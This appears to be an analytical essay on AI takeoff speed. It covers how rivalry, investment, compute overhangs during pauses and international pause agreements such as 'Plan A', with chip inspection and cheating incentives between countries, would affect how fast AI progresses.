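A pause by one developer needn't slow the frontier, because the frontier is whatever the best developer has. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of a rival and stops for six weeks. After a month, the rival reaches the leader's level and carries on, so the pause delays the frontier by only one month. In general, a pause by one company delays the frontier by the length of the pause or of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. When two companies are tied, as OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be in November, a pause by one doesn't delay the frontier unless the other slows down too.

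With a single developer, the same six-week pause would delay the frontier by six weeks. Rivalry therefore keeps one company's caution or accidents from slowing AI progress, even if it doesn't make anyone work harder.

OpenAI internally tracks its models' perplexity, which measures how poorly they predict the next word in a text. Parekh, reading the values off OpenAI's chart, finds that perplexity fell slowly from 2023 to 2025 and steeply in 2026, the year of the pauses. But the score describes a model after pre-training, and OpenAI mainly paused reinforcement learning, which comes later, so it could have lost months of that work without any change in the chart.

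These measures may also miss the abilities that matter most for takeoff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two top-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Whether rivalry raises total investment

Rivalry could also speed up takeoff by leading companies to buy more chips in total. Spending has certainly grown. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they planned to spend about $640 billion during the year, and by October they had raised that to between $720 billion and $740 billion.

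The large cloud companies may spend even more in 2027, up to $1.16 trillion according to a Bank of America estimate cited in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Google, Meta and Amazon together are investing more than their businesses bring in. They had $36 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45 billion short a year later. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that these three companies and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in a day after they published their results. None of the four cut its spending plans for the year in response. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity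 late.

Fear of falling behind would explain this behavior, but so would ordinary demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and the company says it has more customers than its data centers can serve. A merged company would still want to serve those customers, but its parts wouldn't spend money competing with each other for them.

Google's search business is a better example of the effect of rivalry. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention that replaces its own product. Google's AI summaries answer questions that used to send people to pages of links, and growth in its search revenue fell from 19% to 12% within the year. Without competitors, Google would have had good reason to introduce them slowly, but it had to consider that people could ask ChatGPT instead.

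New chip factories take years to build, so more spending doesn't immediately produce more compute. Until those factories open, companies that bid against each other mainly raise the price of chips. In a takeoff that lasts months, rivalry matters mostly through its effect on the chips companies ordered before the takeoff began.

One year of extra investment has a small effect. Planned spending for 2026 rose by about 14% between January and October. If rivalry caused the whole increase, and research compute rose in proportion, the research equation implies progress would be 7% faster with λ at 0.5 and 14% faster with λ at 1.

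However, the effect grows if it continues. Suppose the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year with rivalry and would only double each year without it. After three years, rivalry would have produced almost twice as much compute. A merger of the five American developers would immediately give the leading project 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI has, but slower growth would cancel that advantage after about five and a half years. On these numbers, a merger just before takeoff would give the leading project more compute than continued rivalry would, but a merger in the early 2030s would do so only if takeoff followed within the same decade.

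## Whether slowing down stores up a later jump

So far, we have assumed that developers use new chips as soon as they arrive. If they instead pause frontier AI development while chip factories keep running, unused computing capacity, called a compute overhang, builds up, and progress after the restart may be faster than before the pause.

### How an overhang builds up

A pause of one year could create an overhang in four steps:

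1. Developers stop training more capable models but keep buying chips, perhaps to serve customers.
2. Their stock of chips grows about fourfold, as it did at the five leading American developers in 2025.
3. The pause ends, and they move many of those chips to research at once.
4. They reach each new level of capability with more compute than they would have had without the pause, so they can run more experiments and more AI researchers, and they pass each level sooner.

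Developers normally have to wait for extra compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the result. After a pause, much of that wait is already over because the data centers are running.

A delay creates an overhang only if chips keep accumulating while frontier development stands still. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years, no chips would be made, and AI research would resume at the speed it had before. The pause also has to be fairly long. At fourfold growth a year, OpenAI's stock of chips would have grown only about 5% during its two-week training pause in 2026.

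### Altman's case for hurrying

Sam Altman used this idea in 2023 to argue that AGI would be safer if it came soon. Compute gets cheaper and more plentiful every year, so a developer that reaches human-level AI early has less of it to use for the next stage, which should make takeoff slower.

One objection was that most of the spending on AI was still to come. If AI had become able to automate research in 2023, the leading developer could have multiplied its compute by outbidding other users of chips, so short timelines would have meant a large overhang.

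Altman's claim makes sense for the world's total number of chips, which is smaller at an earlier date. The objection is about the share of those chips that frontier developers aren't yet using, which shrinks as they expand. Waiting longer increases that share only if something, such as a treaty, stops them from expanding.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that hurrying can also backfire. In the model, takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach through more spending, cheaper hardware or better software. If they get there mainly by spending, they leave more of the easy software improvements for AI to find during takeoff. They also have a bigger training cluster, which can run more AI researchers as soon as training ends. When developers use up the room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed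 of takeoff roughly doubles. Many of the numbers are arbitrary, so the direction of this effect matters more than its size.

The model also implies that pausing software research makes a later takeoff faster, which supports Altman's worry about pauses. But it counts against his remedy of hurrying if that means buying more chips. The model assumes that the room for extra spending is fixed. A commenter replied that this room doubles every couple of years as chip production grows, so spending quickly gives it less time to grow.

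Less than a year after Altman made his claim, the press reported that he was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that the plan contradicted his claim, since it would create the abundance of compute he had warned about.

Altman's defenders answered that chips don't form an overhang if developers use them as soon as they're made. AI would then improve steadily, and people could study each new system before the next one arrived. This is a fair reply about idle chips, but it doesn't show that takeoff would be slower. Chip factories take years to build, so much of their output could arrive after AI had begun to automate research. The extra chips would then bring the end of takeoff forward by more than its beginning, shortening it.

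### What a year of waiting does

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how growing compute affects a restart. The model covers the 18 months that AI Futures Project thinks AI would need, at full speed, to get from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts. Progress follows this equation:

speed of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is the capability of the best AI, running from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of that capability, and it rises tenfold over the period. K is the developer's compute, and x is the share used for capabilities research, which is half at full speed. The exponent ε corresponds to λ in the earlier research equation. Gan sets it at 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress.

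Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a one-year pause. If a developer then gives research an eighth of its compute, research gets as much as half would have provided a year earlier. The developer goes through takeoff at the original speed, one year late, and can use the other seven-eighths of its compute for safety research or customers.

An overhang therefore doesn't have to make takeoff faster. In one of Gan's policies, the developer spends the whole year on safety research and then keeps research on capabilities at an eighth. If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to meet Gan's limit on monthly risk, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. In the full-speed scenario it is 75%, which is another of AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the 8% is only what the assumptions imply.

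The share of compute needed for research depends on how fast compute grows. After a year in which compute only doubled, the developer would need a quarter of it to go through takeoff at the original speed.

It could also simply go back to giving research half of its compute. The following example is the author's own calculation from Gan's equation, not one of Gan's results. A developer pauses for a year at the start of takeoff and then returns to full speed. If its compute has grown C-fold by then, the rest of takeoff takes:

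months after restart = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √C)

The 1.83 makes takeoff last 18 months when C is 1. In every row, compute doubles every six months once the pause is over.

| What happens to chips during the pause | Compute at restart | Takeoff after restart | Date takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no pause | not applicable | 18 months | month 18 |
| They keep doubling every six months | 4 times | 11.2 months | month 23.2 |
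| They grow at the world's recent rate | 2.5 times | 13.3 months | month 25.3 |
| A cap allows one doubling | 2 times | 14.4 months | month 26.4 |
| A cap allows no new chips | unchanged | 18 months | month 30 |

Without a cap, the year-long pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, because the chips added during the pause shorten the rest of takeoff by about seven months. If the developer gets no new chips during the pause, the delay is the full year. None of the pauses makes takeoff end sooner than it would have without a pause. Even without a cap, the developer gets a year to study AI that can already automate software engineering.

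A cap on installing chips would achieve much less if factories kept making chips and stockpiled them, since developers could install the stockpile soon after the restart. A cap that lasted beyond the pause would do more. With no new chips until takeoff was over, takeoff would last about 32 months after the restart.

The timing of the pause also matters. At full speed, the second half of Gan's capability scale takes about three months, and Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger is in that half. If the developer pauses for a year at the halfway point and its chips keep doubling every six months, it gets through the second half in about a month and a half. Takeoff ends more than ten months later than it would without a pause, but the most dangerous part goes by almost twice as fast.

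### Why agreements may get harder to keep

An overhang also makes it easier to cheat on a joint pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the model to two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries.

If the follower secretly restarts on the first day of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarts after a year, it has more chips and needs 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed by then, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

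Inspectors then have to look more often to make cheating a bad bet. Eventually, inspection costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would choose to continue |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
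| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |

If nobody added chips, the time needed to catch up wouldn't shrink, and this particular pressure on the agreement would disappear.

The general result is more convincing than the dates, which depend on invented values for what each country gains from surviving and from being in control. Being overtaken may also not be decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader, which has stopped, but the leader still finishes takeoff first once it restarts, so cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

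Both of Gan's papers also assume that a pause doesn't change how many chips people buy. Developers that can't train better models might buy fewer. But in 2026 the big cloud companies had more customers than they could serve, so demand for today's AI might keep orders high.

### Plan A and its growing stock of chips

A pause agreement can limit what people do with chips, how many chips they have, or both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning dangerous research and limiting the size of training runs, with the limits enforced by tracking chips and checking how people use them. Limits on use leave existing AI services running, and governments can loosen them in stages, but if the agreement collapses, every chip is available for a race. Limits on growth in the number of chips leave less compute for a race, but also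 less for customers and safety research.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement that closely controls chips but lets their number grow. The group calls it "Plan A" and says it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

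According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and move almost all chips into data centers that both can inspect. Meanwhile, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until the pause.

Plan A favors progress from bigger training runs over better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but nobody can take back an idea once it has spread. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, therefore argues that more compute is good under an agreement, provided that governments prepare for the agreement to break down. It considers a breakdown a bigger risk than a secret project.

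If the pause broke down late, a huge stock of chips would be available for a race. Even if the stock only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold over the five years. With Gan's ε of 0.5, research could then restart more than five times as fast as when it stopped.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if Plan A broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never tried it. How much danger this adds depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion was already almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a software explosion, the chips stored up under Plan A could make one possible.

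Unused software would also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies must publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country breaking the agreement could start using the banned algorithms almost immediately.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country destroys the compute the other has built since the agreement began if the agreement fails. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, suggests kill switches that the rival controls. Another option is to build data centers in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival can destroy them without starting a world war.

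This could remove most of the hardware overhang if it works before a defector gets far ahead. The chips that existed before the agreement and the published algorithms would remain. The race that followed would probably still be faster than the one the agreement stopped, because everyone would have better software.

### What changes when a few actors hold the chips

AI chips are easier to monitor when they are concentrated. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar estimate, that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Concentration also means that fewer parties have to keep an agreement.

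But each of those holders would have a large stock of compute to use if it broke the agreement. If a developer kept OpenAI's 11% share of the world's compute through a one-year pause while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would end up with more than a quarter of the compute that existed worldwide when the pause began. A small company that broke the agreement would have far less.

A single project would also find it easier to restart slowly. It could give research an eighth of its compute, as in Gan's example, without worrying that a domestic rival would go back to giving research half. Several developers would each have to trust the others not to do that, or rely on a regulator to stop them. An overhang is therefore more likely to cause a faster takeoff when several rivals hold it, unless the single project has a foreign rival close behind.

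An agreement can be hard to reach even between only two parties if they are evenly matched. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the cost of inspection in the main example, the two countries would never agree to pause, but they could if inspection cost half as much.

If a pause covers only the largest developers, smaller ones could catch up. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' training compute would reach their paused level in about ten months. It would probably take longer, since the developer would have fewer new discoveries to copy. Once the pause ended, the leaders could use their larger stock of chips to pull ahead again.

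The number of outsiders matters more in a long pause. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that more and more companies and countries would get enough compute and software for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. Ordinary computers might eventually become a concern too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests that governments may need to limit production of consumer hardware with tradable permits, or require chips that can't train AI, if production is on track to roughly double.
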